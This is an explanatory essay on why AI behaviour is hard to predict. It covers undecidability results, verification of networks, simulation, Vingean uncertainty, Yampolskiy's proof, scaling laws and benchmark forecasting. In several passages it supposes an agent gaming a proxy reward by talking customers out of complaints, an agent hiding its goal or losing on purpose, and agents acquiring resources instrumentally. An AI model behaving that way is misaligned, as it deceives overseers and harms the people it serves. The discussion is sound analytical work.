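Repeated squaring shows why it may be impossible to predict a model's final answer without generating the whole chain of thought. If you start with 3, then repeatedly square the number and keep only the remainder after dividing by 55, you get 9, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and so on. Anyone who knows that 55 is 5 × 11 can use a theorem about remainders to calculate the thousandth result, 36, directly. But if the divisor has many hundreds of digits and its factors are secret, nobody knows a method that is much quicker than doing the squarings in order. If a model's answer depends on such a calculation, anyone predicting the answer has to do the calculation too.

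More generally, if some problems in P are not in TC⁰, then transformers with a chain of thought can do some tasks that no transformer can do in one pass. Computer scientists expect that such problems exist, but as Kolaitis and Sengupta note, nobody has proved it. If the two classes were the same, circuits of fixed depth could replace every chain of thought of polynomial length.

Even if the conjecture is true, forecasters may lose little in practice. It implies only that no shortcut works on every input, and one that works on nearly all of them may be enough. For example, a clerk who knows the kitchen shop's policy can predict that its agent will refuse a refund on a kettle bought three years ago, without reading the 500 tokens the agent might write first. The theorems also describe what a transformer could compute with ideal weights, which may differ greatly from what training produces.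 Kolaitis and Sengupta say that relating these results to the behaviour of real trained models is a central challenge.

### Rice's theorem

The argument from undecidability starts from Turing's halting problem and does not depend on any unproved conjecture. Suppose a program H could determine, for any program and input, whether the program would eventually stop. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs for ever if H predicts that D will stop, and stops if H predicts that D will run for ever. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

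In 1953 Henry Rice extended this result from stopping to everything else that programs do. For example, if a checker could decide whether any given program will ever promise a forbidden refund, it could also solve the halting problem. For any program X and input *w*, we could write a chatbot that responds to every message by running X on *w*, ignoring the result, and then promising a forbidden refund. The chatbot would make that promise if and only if X stops on *w*, so the checker would tell us whether X stops, which is impossible to decide in general.

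*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the general proof, which works for any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. The proof does not apply to properties of a program's description, such as having at most 100 internal states, which a checker can count.

These theorems rule out a single method that is right about every program. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) draws a more sweeping conclusion from such results. It claims that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable and irreducible ways, and that powerful enough models will therefore be unpredictable. But for one particular model and one particular policy, the answer is either yes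 or no, so one of two trivial programs, which print "yes" and "no", gives the correct answer. If we don't know which one, the obstacle is a lack of knowledge or resources, not undecidability.

*Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* makes a similar claim about autonomy. It argues that an agent that has a memory, generates its own actions, and can read from and write to its surroundings could imitate a universal Turing machine by using those surroundings as the tape, so some questions about its behaviour are undecidable. The argument assumes that the agent can pursue any goal, including this imitation, and that the tape never runs out. The second assumption is not absurd for an agent that keeps notes in files. But the undecidable questions have no deadline, such as whether the agent will ever reach its goal. If we know the rules of its surroundings, we can find out whether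 it will reach the goal within 1,000 steps by running 1,000 steps.

### Machines that always stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, draw a more practical conclusion from Rice's theorem. They imagine a "judge", a program that takes an AI model's input and output and returns true if the output is acceptable. No algorithm can decide, for an arbitrary model, whether the judge would accept all its outputs. They stress that this result concerns arbitrary models, and recommend that developers build models from parts with proven properties rather than try to verify whatever training produces. *Scientific Reports* published the paper in 2025 as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*.

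Melo and colleagues' main requirement is that the system always stops. A single pass through a neural network always stops because it has a fixed number of operations. Running the model in a loop can remove this guarantee, since a chatbot may never produce the token that ends its reply, and an agent's software may keep calling the model. Melo and colleagues suggest adding a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps.

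Melo and colleagues also propose running the judge on every output and replacing anything it rejects with a harmless stock answer. The judge then approves everything that leaves the system, even if nobody understands how the model works. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing the judge. Checking that a refund is no more than £50 takes one line of code, but nobody knows how to write a program that recognises every misleading sentence.

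However, people may not be able to check a system even if it always stops. A chatbot could, for example, receive a message of *n* characters and run some program X for *n* steps. If X has stopped by then, the chatbot promises a refund that its policy forbids, and otherwise it gives the shop's opening hours. The chatbot always replies in a finite time, but some message will make it break the policy if and only if X eventually stops. A checker that worked for every chatbot of this kind would again solve the halting problem.

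The question becomes decidable if messages also have a maximum length, which Melo and colleagues assume in their main example. If an input has *L* bits, a checker can try all 2^*L* possibilities. Real language models have a maximum length too, so checking them is decidable, but it would take too much computation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a maximum length of 256,000 tokens, there are 10^1,280,000 possible inputs of full length. Melo and colleagues suggest that engineers should aim for systems that they can check in something like 2⁸⁰ steps, which is the number of possible ten-character messages at eight bits per character.

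### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita's June 2026 preprint is partly a reply to Melo and colleagues. He accepts that an exhaustive search can in principle certify one fixed, finite system, though it may require too much computation to be practical. Chess, for example, is finite but has around 10⁴⁴ positions. He objects that a guarantee for a general AI able to rewrite its own code must cover every finite system it might become.

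He argues that no algorithm can provide this, because of a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. The theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether the statement is true in all finite structures. The proof represents the run of a Turing machine as a grid, with time along one side and the tape's cells along the other. A logical statement can describe the starting tape, the rules for each step, and the machine reaching its final state. Some finite grid fits this description only if the machine stops. An algorithm that could tell whether such a grid exists would therefore solve the halting problem.

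The theorem depends on the structures having no size limit. If engineers cap the memory, there are only finitely many configurations to check, so the question is decidable again, though checking them all would take an absurd amount of computation. A company that runs its agent on one server only needs a guarantee that covers that server.

Gumbau Mezquita's other main result is about self-modification, which he represents as a rule that turns each program into its successor. He uses Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can tell in advance, for every program, whether the change will leave its safety status the same. From this he concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate of safety.

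This conclusion is stronger than Gumbau Mezquita's theorem supports. The theorem assumes that the rule for self-modification turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and it concerns a checker that has to handle every program. Suppose the shop's agent can rewrite its own instructions every night, but a separate payment program blocks any refund above £50. The cap holds as long as the agent cannot alter the payment program, even if the agent never stops changing. Gumbau Mezquita notes that the theorem no longer applies if developers restrict which changes a system may make, though the system then loses some capacity for self-improvement.

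Developers can also stop the system after each change and check the new version before it resumes. If the system keeps running during the check, the new version will act before anyone knows whether it is safe. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that whether a particular system ever goes wrong is an empirical question that no general theorem can answer.

### What engineers can prove about a network

Engineers can use formal verification to prove that a neural network meets a precise requirement for all inputs in a given range, without running the network on each one.

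Suppose a tiny network receives two numbers, *x* and *y*, each between 0 and 1, and uses them to set a refund, measured in hundreds of pounds. One unit computes *x* − *y*, the other computes *y* − *x*, and each replaces a negative result with 0. The network then adds the two outputs. The owner wants proof that no refund will exceed £100. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each unit gives at most 1 and the refund is at most £200. This quick proof is correct, but it doesn't show that refunds stay within £100.

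A better proof covers the infinitely many possible inputs in two short cases. If *x* is at least as large as *y*, the second unit gives 0 and the first gives at most 1. If *y* is larger, the first gives 0 and the second gives at most 1. The refund can therefore never exceed £100.

Larger networks are harder because each unit of this kind can be on or off, so 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these can never occur, and quick bounds like the first one can rule out many others. Melo and colleagues mention a procedure by Balestriero and LeCun that lists the regions of input where a network behaves as a simple linear formula, as ours does in each of the two cases.

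As of 2026, proofs of this kind mostly cover narrow properties of fairly small networks. Engineers can prove, for instance, that slight changes to the pixels of a particular image will not change the label a network gives it. Nobody has proved that a large language model will never mislead a customer, and a faster computer would not be enough, because nobody has stated that requirement as a formula.

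The safeguards that Gumbau Mezquita lists for advanced AI mostly limit what a system can do and don't prove anything about how the trained model behaves. Examples are a simple monitor that blocks some actions, a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan, and isolation from outside networks. Another safeguard requires the agent to prove that each action is safe before taking it. A simple program can check these proofs quickly, but the agent cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too complex.

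### Running a copy first

Even if a model is irreducible and nobody can prove anything useful about it, its developers can still run it and see what it does. Wolfram compares a world run by AIs to the weather, which people can only partly predict. But people can copy a model and try it out beforehand, which they can't do with the weather.

Forecasters cannot copy the atmosphere because they cannot measure it exactly, and in a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, gives a formula for how far ahead a forecast can reach:

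$$T=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\delta}{C\varepsilon}$$

Here ε is the error in the initial measurement, δ is the largest error the forecaster will accept, λ is the rate at which errors grow, and *C* is a constant. If errors double every day, measurements that are ten times more accurate extend the forecast by only 3.3 days.

A model's weights and prompt are digital, so a copy can start with no error. Ganguly suggests that language models may drift over long chains of reasoning, much as chaotic systems do, but describes this as "illustrative rather than empirical". Irreducibility does not prevent forecasting by running a copy either, because it rules out only shortcuts. The shop's supplier can run thousands of copies side by side before the real agent talks to its first customer.

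To reproduce the original's exact words, the copy must also make the same random token choices. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that many systems narrow these choices with top-K sampling, which keeps only the K most likely tokens, or top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities total at least *p*. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. Top-K sampling with K = 2 keeps the first two and rescales their probabilities to 62.5% and 37.5%. Top-p sampling with *p* = 0.9 keeps the first three. In both cases, the software usually draws from a random number generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. If the supplier records the seed, the copy can repeat the draws.

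An exact copy also has to perform its additions in the same order as the original, even at temperature zero, because of the rounding differences that Thinking Machines Lab found. In their proofs, Li and colleagues define every sum as a series of rounded additions in a fixed order. No theorem rules out using a fixed order on a real server, though doing so slows the server somewhat.

A harder problem is that the copy does not include the world in which the agent will work. Wolfram's argument covers this, since it holds if either the AI or its environment is irreducible. He gives the example of an AI in charge of important systems when an earthquake unlike any seen before strikes, and says we won't know what the AI will do until it happens. A supplier could describe such an earthquake to a copy and watch how it responds, but only if somebody had thought of that kind of earthquake.

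The agent also changes the situations it meets. The supplier might test a new version by replaying old conversations, including one where a customer complained about a cracked dish. If the old version apologised and the new one asks for a photograph, the rest of the recording no longer applies, because the customer was replying to an apology. The supplier then has to guess what she would have written, or have another model play her part. The copy will show exactly how the agent responds to that invented customer, but the real one may send a photograph, lose her temper or call her bank.

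## Predicting an agent more capable than the predictor

Rule 30 is hard to predict even though it isn't intelligent. Some writers on AI expect a further difficulty with systems that are smarter than we are. They argue that if an AI makes better decisions than any person could, nobody can know in advance what it will decide, because anyone who knew could make the same decisions.

The idea goes back to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would create an intelligence greater than their own, and wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out possibilities in their heads. He concluded that machines able to run such trials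 much faster still would differ from us as much as we differ from animals, and that our existing models of the world would no longer apply. Vinge reported that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to work out what technology would do.

Vinge later made a milder claim. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson published critical comments he had invited on the idea in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. In the open email discussion that followed (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Vinge wrote that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". If progress only becomes harder to understand, forecasts may still be worth making.

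### Unpredictable moves, predictable results

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who debated the subject with Wolfram in 2024, described what such forecasts might look like. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov plays chess better than a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky was too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. He would guess that either man would make whichever move looked best to him, so his guesses would be the same for both. His belief that Kasparov was better affected only his forecast of the result, in which he gave a Kasparov win a higher probability than a draw or a loss.

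Chess ratings make this precise. In the system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, a player with rating *R*ₐ who meets an opponent with rating *R*ᵦ has an expected score of

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_b-R_a)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal players expect 0.5 each. If the opponent is 800 points stronger, the exponent is 2 and the expected score is 1/101, or just under 0.01. Over a hundred games the weaker player should expect to lose about 99 of the 100 points. She can work this out from two numbers, without knowing anything about openings or endgames, but she cannot name the moves that will beat her. If she could reliably find moves that good, she would play them herself and her rating would rise.

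The LessWrong forum entry *Vingean uncertainty* defines the term as the state of mind in which we grow less confident about a program's exact actions, and more confident about their outcome, as the program becomes more intelligent. Vinge's principle covers only the actions. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, says that anyone who writes a program that plays superhuman chess gives up the ability to predict its exact moves "without machine aid". A short explainer, *What is Vinge's principle?*, limits this to "rich" domains, where the weaker party cannot make perfect decisions. Noughts and crosses is not rich, because a careful child can learn to play it perfectly and no superintelligence could do better.

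Someone facing a strong opponent can therefore be unsure of the next move and still have expectations about the result. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* compares such an opponent with one who picks at random among reasonable-looking moves. A weak player may be just as unsure of the random opponent's next move as of a champion's, yet expect a very different result.

Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the car will turn at any junction, but he is confident that it will reach the airport, and he would be equally confident if the friend lived in another part of town. To predict this, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight and can find the way.

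Readers of the post objected that this was nothing special, since a pinball follows an unpredictable path and still ends up in the hole at the bottom. Similarly, a thermostat set to 20°C makes the room's temperature predictable, although nobody can say when the heating will come on without knowing the weather and how many people will visit. One commenter answered that the odds of each bounce are enough to work out where the pinball will go, while odds for each of Kasparov's moves are not enough to predict that he will win. That is true if a weak player estimates the odds, but someone who knew the correct odds for both players in every position could simulate the games and find out who usually won. The thermostat is closer to Yudkowsky's point, because it corrects whatever pushes the room away from its target. Yudkowsky himself thought "intelligence" too narrow a word for such cases and preferred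 "optimization process".

### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, presents the claim about actions as a theorem. He argues that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person.
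2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition nobody is that smart, so the supposition was false.

A pocket calculator multiplies two eight-digit numbers faster and more reliably than almost anyone can in their head, but a person with a pencil and a few minutes can still predict what it will display. To exclude cases like this, the proof has to assume that the predictor works unaided and has no more time than the system does.

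People disagree about how much extra time would help a predictor. If a chess engine examines a billion positions before it moves, a person checking one position a second nonstop would need almost 32 years to do the same. Vinge doubted that time alone could close the gap. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours running faster, from a strong form that is better in kind, and asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would reach any human insight. The comparison is imperfect because people, unlike dogs, can follow written instructions that they don't understand. In principle, a person could therefore work through an AI's program by hand, though for a large model that would take far longer than a lifetime.

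A predictor with a copy of the agent can run it and see what it decides, without needing to be patient or clever. Arbital's phrase "without machine aid" excludes this kind of help. Yampolskiy could reply that the person and the copy together are as capable as the original, so his theorem still stands. But a developer who wants to know what a system will do in a given situation rarely cares whether she predicted it without help.

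The proof can also show at most that a person cannot predict *every* decision of a more capable agent, which is all that "consistently" requires. A beginner can predict a superintelligence's next chess move when it is in check and has only one legal move. Even predicting all of a system's decisions in one job doesn't make someone as capable as the system. A clerk might foresee every refund decision of a brilliant agent because the kitchen shop's policy leaves it no choice.

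Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can beat chance, though he expects it to work less well for superintelligent systems in new domains. He suggests measuring unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, the difference between a forecaster's beliefs before and after she sees what happens. In the simplest case, where she gave probability *p* to what happened, her surprise is log₂(1/*p*) bits. If our weaker chess player thinks ten replies are equally likely, her surprise is 3.3 bits whichever one she sees. If she also put a 99% chance on losing the game and then loses, her surprise at the result is only about 0.01 bits.

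A statistical forecast can be made without observing the system's behaviour. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a programme at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) for estimating from a network's weights how often it would do something unacceptable, even if it never did so in any sample. This would suit a forecaster who has the agent's code but cannot make decisions as good as the agent's. The programme still lacks several components, including estimation methods that work on a wide range of networks.

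Yampolskiy concludes that, because AI is unpredictable, completely safe AI will never be possible. His proof is not enough to show this, because people can sometimes limit what a system does without predicting its choices, as with the £50 cap on refunds. Such a cap protects only against harms that somebody thought of in advance.

### What physics, economics and values leave predictable

Yampolskiy quotes two people who replied to Hanson's invitation and thought Vinge had given up on prediction too early. Michael Nielsen, a physicist, called it "ridiculous" to claim that nobody could make useful predictions about a world dominated by AI. He proposed starting with what physics rules out. For example, if nothing travels faster than light, no AI will send a message the 17,000 kilometres from London to Sydney in less than about 57 milliseconds. Theorems about computation also apply to a superintelligence,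 so it could not solve the halting problem for every program.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, he thought economics would predict some of their behaviour. An agent buying warehouse space, for example, will probably not pay £100 when an identical unit next door costs £80. But he suspected that there might not be several competitors. His most ambitious suggestion was to look at the values of the people who create the superintelligence. Since it could reshape the world to fit its own values, and its creators could influence those values, narrowing down the plausible ones would also narrow down the likely futures.

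Some of these forecasts are more secure than others. The limit on messages to Sydney holds whatever an AI's goals are. The forecast of expansion into space assumes that the AI has some use for more matter and energy, and the forecast from values assumes that its creators succeed in giving it the values they intended.

Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the email discussion, questioned the comparison of people facing a superintelligence with insects facing people. He pointed out that insects do predict us in the respects that matter to them. Butterflies keep away from large animals, including humans, and lice and cockroaches have long lived off us without any idea of our inner lives. We might likewise predict simple things about a far superior mind. However, Finney's examples come from species that survived, and avoiding large animals does not protect a butterfly when a farmer ploughs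 up its meadow.

The more completely a forecaster knows an agent's surroundings, the more she can predict from them. Yudkowsky (2015) observes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. She knows this because the program can only output moves. An agent that can send emails and spend money has many more outputs, and some of them affect people, whose psychology nobody knows as well as the rules of chess. Yampolskiy quotes a related argument from Arbital that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated what people in the twentieth would be able to do, even though both had the same kind of brain, and that we have no strong reason to think our own list of possibilities is complete.

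### When the goal is unknown

The Elo forecast assumes that both players are trying to win. Suppose a grandmaster plays a child rated 800 points lower, and she may have decided to lose on purpose to encourage him. If there is a 90% chance that she is trying to win, and she always loses when she means to, her expected score falls from 0.99 to 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.89. Making her 1,600 points stronger than the child instead of 800 raises it only to 0.90. However strong she is, her expected score cannot exceed the probability that she is trying to win.

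Greater ability can even make a result harder to predict when we don't know the agent's goal. A player rated 800 Elo points below her opponent scores about 1% if she tries to win and 0% if she tries to lose, so we can predict the result without knowing what she wants. A player rated 800 points above her opponent scores about 99% if she tries to win and 0% if she tries to lose, so if we have no idea what she wants, we can do little better than guess.

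Being wrong about an agent's goal is worse than being openly unsure of it. If Yudkowsky's friend thinks the flight leaves from the city's other airport, good driving will take them to the wrong place just as reliably. AI developers risk a similar mistake when they train a system on a stand-in for what they want. Suppose the supplier rewards the kitchen shop's agent for closing complaints, because closed complaints are easier to count than solved ones. An agent of modest ability may have no better way to close a complaint than to solve it, so the shop owner, who thinks solving complaints is the goal, will predict its results well. A more capable agent might be able to talk customers into withdrawing their complaints. The number of closed complaints would keep rising as expected, but customers with broken kettles would get nothing.

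Someone who correctly identifies an agent's goal can still infer little about side effects. Knowing only that the car will reach the airport, they cannot tell whether it will jump red lights. We assume a friend won't because we know many other things friends care about. Yampolskiy argues that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world and that the great majority are unsafe. This does not establish how likely an agent is to take an unsafe path, because agents do not choose paths at random. But skill at planning is no reason to expect an agent to avoid running over a pedestrian if nothing in its goal counts against doing so.

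We can predict some of an agent's behaviour even when we don't know its goal. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Arbital's contributors imagine finding a giant alien machine. We could guess from its superconducting cables that it was built to move electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. Similarly, Yampolskiy expects all sufficiently intelligent agents to converge on certain instrumental goals, such as acquiring money or computing power, which are useful for almost any purpose. "All" is probably too strong, since an agent that only has to answer one question and then stop may have little use for either. Where the forecast does apply, we can predict that an agent may gather resources, but not what it will use them for.

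Forecasters therefore need some way to find out what a system is aiming at. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, could look at their own design. Yudkowsky explains in *Vingean reflection* that they did not know which moves it would make, but their knowledge of how it searched through possible games justified their belief that it was trying to win. Chess also has an exact definition of winning. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, points out that a reliable design is beneficial only if the agent pursues desirable outcomes. Because "beneficial behavior" is hard to define, the agenda proposes studying how to build agents that learn what to value.

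Deep Blue's team wrote its search, but no programmer wrote a goal into a language model's weights. The model's developers have to infer its goal, mostly from its past behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour for a long time. An agent that aims to close complaints and one that aims to solve them will have identical records until it is easier to persuade someone to drop a complaint than to fix the problem.

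## What can be forecast before a model is trained

Nobody can run or inspect a model before it is trained, so forecasters have only the record of smaller and older models. Developers can often use this record to predict accurately how well a larger model will guess the next token, but they have had much less success predicting what it will be able to do.

### Scaling laws

Developers measure a language model's errors by its loss. They show the model text it did not train on, note the probability *p* it gave to each token that actually came next, and average −ln *p* over all tokens. A loss of 4 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1.8% for the right token, and a loss of 2 to about 13.5%. A lower loss is better, but no model can reach zero on ordinary text, because writers could often have chosen a different word.

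A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates this loss to the model's size, data and training computation. Hoffmann and colleagues published a well-known version in 2022:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. Researchers find the constants by fitting the formula to small training runs. If they increase size and data in a fixed proportion, they can often use the simpler formula *L* = *E* + *A*/*C*^α, where the amount of computation *C* is the only variable and the constants are different.

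Suppose three small runs use 1, 10 and 100 units of computation and reach losses of 4.0, 3.0 and 2.5. The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 1.0 and the next by 0.5. If each further tenfold increase lowers the loss by half as much as the one before, the loss will level off at 2. The fitted formula is *L* = 2 + 2/*C*^0.3, where *L* is the loss and *C* is the computation, which gives a forecast of 2.06 for a run with 1,000 times the largest run's computation.

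Small errors grow in such a long extrapolation. If the third run had reached 2.55 instead of 2.5, the same method would have given 2.22, so an error of 0.05 in one measurement would have moved the forecast by about 0.15. Developers therefore fit their formulas to many runs.

OpenAI used this method for GPT-4, released in March 2023. According to its technical report, it predicted the model's final loss accurately from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. OpenAI also extrapolated an average result on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models with a thousandth of the computation (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, 2025). Results on individual problems did not always improve with scale, even though the average did.

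A year before GPT-4's release, Ganguli and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, called it paradoxical that a model's loss is predictable while its specific capabilities, inputs and outputs are not. They thought the predictability encouraged companies to build larger models quickly, while the unpredictability made the consequences of releasing them hard to anticipate. The kitchen shop's supplier might predict its next model's loss to two decimal places without knowing whether the model will be able to settle a dispute with a courier in Polish.

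### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They concluded that extrapolating the performance of smaller models is not enough to predict such an ability, and asked whether further scaling would produce more emergent abilities.

In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that emergence was a "mirage" created by the way researchers scored the tests. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If a model has the same chance of getting each token right, independently of the others, its chance of a perfect answer is that number multiplied by itself once for every token:

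| Chance of getting each token right | All 10 tokens right | All 100 tokens right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | almost 0% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% |

On the ten-token test, a steady improvement in per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.99 looks like an ability that appears suddenly. Researchers can easily miss the early stages. A model that gets each token right half of the time gets all ten right only about 0.1% of the time, so it has about an 82% chance of scoring zero on a test of 200 questions.

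Some jumps in ability remain however performance is scored. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. This is a good counterexample to the claim that emergence is always a mirage, but the jump is still foreseeable, because anyone who has worked out the minimum can predict that models with fewer layers will fail.

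*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, reports that smoother measures remove some jumps but not others. When researchers train the same model from several random starting points, the results sometimes fall into two separate groups. For an ability that varies in this way, the best possible forecast before training may be a probability that the model will acquire it.

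### Forecasting when a model will manage a task

Even where Schaeffer and colleagues are right, most people who want a forecast don't care about the share of correct tokens. The shop's owner wants to know when a model will be able to write a claim to the courier without mistakes. A smooth measure helps her only if she can convert it into a rate of perfect claims, and the conversion magnifies small errors. If she expects 98% of the tokens to be right and 99% are, she will forecast a success rate of 13% for a claim of 100 tokens, when the true rate is 37%.

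The conversion also depends on how the mistakes are distributed across answers. A model could get 90% of tokens right by writing nine perfect answers in ten and one that is wrong throughout. Its success rate on ten-token answers would be 90%, compared with the 35% in the table.

A smooth measure can give warning of an ability before any test score does. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) uses one for tests of mathematics, trivia and programming on which small and medium-sized models do little better than chance, so that their accuracy has almost no predictive value. The measure converts the probability a model gives the correct answer into bits per byte of text, with fewer bits meaning a higher probability. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 1 in 1,024 needs 10 bits to encode it, and one that gives it 1 in 32 needs only 5, although both would almost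 always answer wrongly.

Researchers can forecast an ability before training only if they have test questions with correct answers. They cannot forecast an ability that nobody has thought of testing, such as a new way of persuading customers to buy.

### How often test scores follow the curve

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, fitted one scaling law for loss and another for errors on tests. Training the small models used to fit the laws took about 100 hours on an A100 chip for the loss law and about 1,000 for the error law. They forecast the average error over 17 tests they had selected from a collection of 46.

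In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 downstream tasks individually. Only 18, or 39%, showed smooth and predictable improvement. On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated widely or showed no trend.

The 39% comes from one group's models and is not a general rate. Lourie and colleagues found that a task's curve can change shape from one set of experiments to another. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' experiments but followed a clean curve in another group's, which used a different number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the other group's models showed no trend because their losses were too similar. Which training data looked better sometimes depended on the text researchers used to measure the loss.

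Krajewski and colleagues got better results with a formula that goes straight from computation to accuracy *Q*:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Suppose that a model answers 50% of questions correctly and that each tenfold increase in computation halves −ln *Q*. The next two models in the series will then score 71% and 84%. Going back the other way, the smaller models scored 25%, 6% and 0.4%. Someone who had seen only the smallest two might not have expected the rise to 50%, but all six scores lie on one smooth curve. (For multiple-choice tests, Krajewski and colleagues first rescale the scores so that guessing counts as zero.)

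Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion weights and used the smaller runs to forecast runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. Across 12 benchmarks, the forecasts were off by two percentage points on average. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In a separate comparison, forecasts that first predicted the loss and then converted it into a score were off by more than four points, while forecasts of the score itself were off by 1.5. They attribute the difference to errors in the first stage that grow in the second.

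Their results conflict with those of Lourie and colleagues less than the two titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues kept the training recipe and data mixture fixed and left out of each fit any run that scored less than five percentage points above chance. In the example above, they would discard the model that scored 0.4%. The method can therefore forecast how an ability will grow once it has appeared, but not when it will first appear. It also depends on the training data, since their models did no better than chance on programming and mathematics when trained on general web text alone.

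*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) extends the range of such forecasts somewhat, predicting accuracy across an 18-fold increase in computation with roughly half the error of existing methods.

Researchers disagree about how well a model's loss predicts its test scores. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, average scores plotted against loss followed a single curve across model sizes and training methods. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) found that loss fell steadily with scale, but results varied widely between tasks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* reports that, among reasoning models from different families, loss had a rank correlation with performance of only 0.36 (1 would mean identical rankings), compared with 0.81 for the paper's own measures.

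Differences in training data probably explain part of this. The review *Small-Scale Experiments* (August 2026) cites evidence that loss corresponds to capability as long as the training data stay the same. It adds that careful scoring reduces the irregularities in individual tasks but does not remove them. Forecasts are safest for averages over many tasks, which were more predictable than many of the individual scores in several studies cited by *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (October 2026).

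### A steady index and an abrupt benchmark

An average can rise steadily even if every part of it changes abruptly. If 100 tasks each jump from 0% to 100% in a single step, but at different times, the average climbs one point at a time. As with coarse-graining, the simpler picture leaves out some detail, in this case which task will jump next.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In an analysis of data from 1 September 2026, it found that the best score had risen in a straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. That is roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o (128.8), released in May 2024, and its later model o1 (142.7). The line, which Epoch AI fitted to record-setting models up to June 2026, reaches 164.5 on 13 August. The best score by then was still 162.5, which is within the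 forecast's 90% interval of 161.2 to 169.9.

That slope reflects a change in how developers train their models. Epoch AI fitted a separate line to the best models not trained to reason at length in a chain of thought, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. That line rises by only 6 points a year and would reach about 144 in June 2026, more than 18 points below the actual record. A forecaster who relied on it would have missed the faster progress after OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024.

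Individual benchmarks can move much faster than the index. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation published the benchmark in March 2026, its paper *ARC-AGI-3* reported that the best AI model scored 0.50%. Less than six months later, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize, reported that the new model scored 62.7% under the same standard conditions. Epoch AI's trend line rose by about 7 points over the same period.

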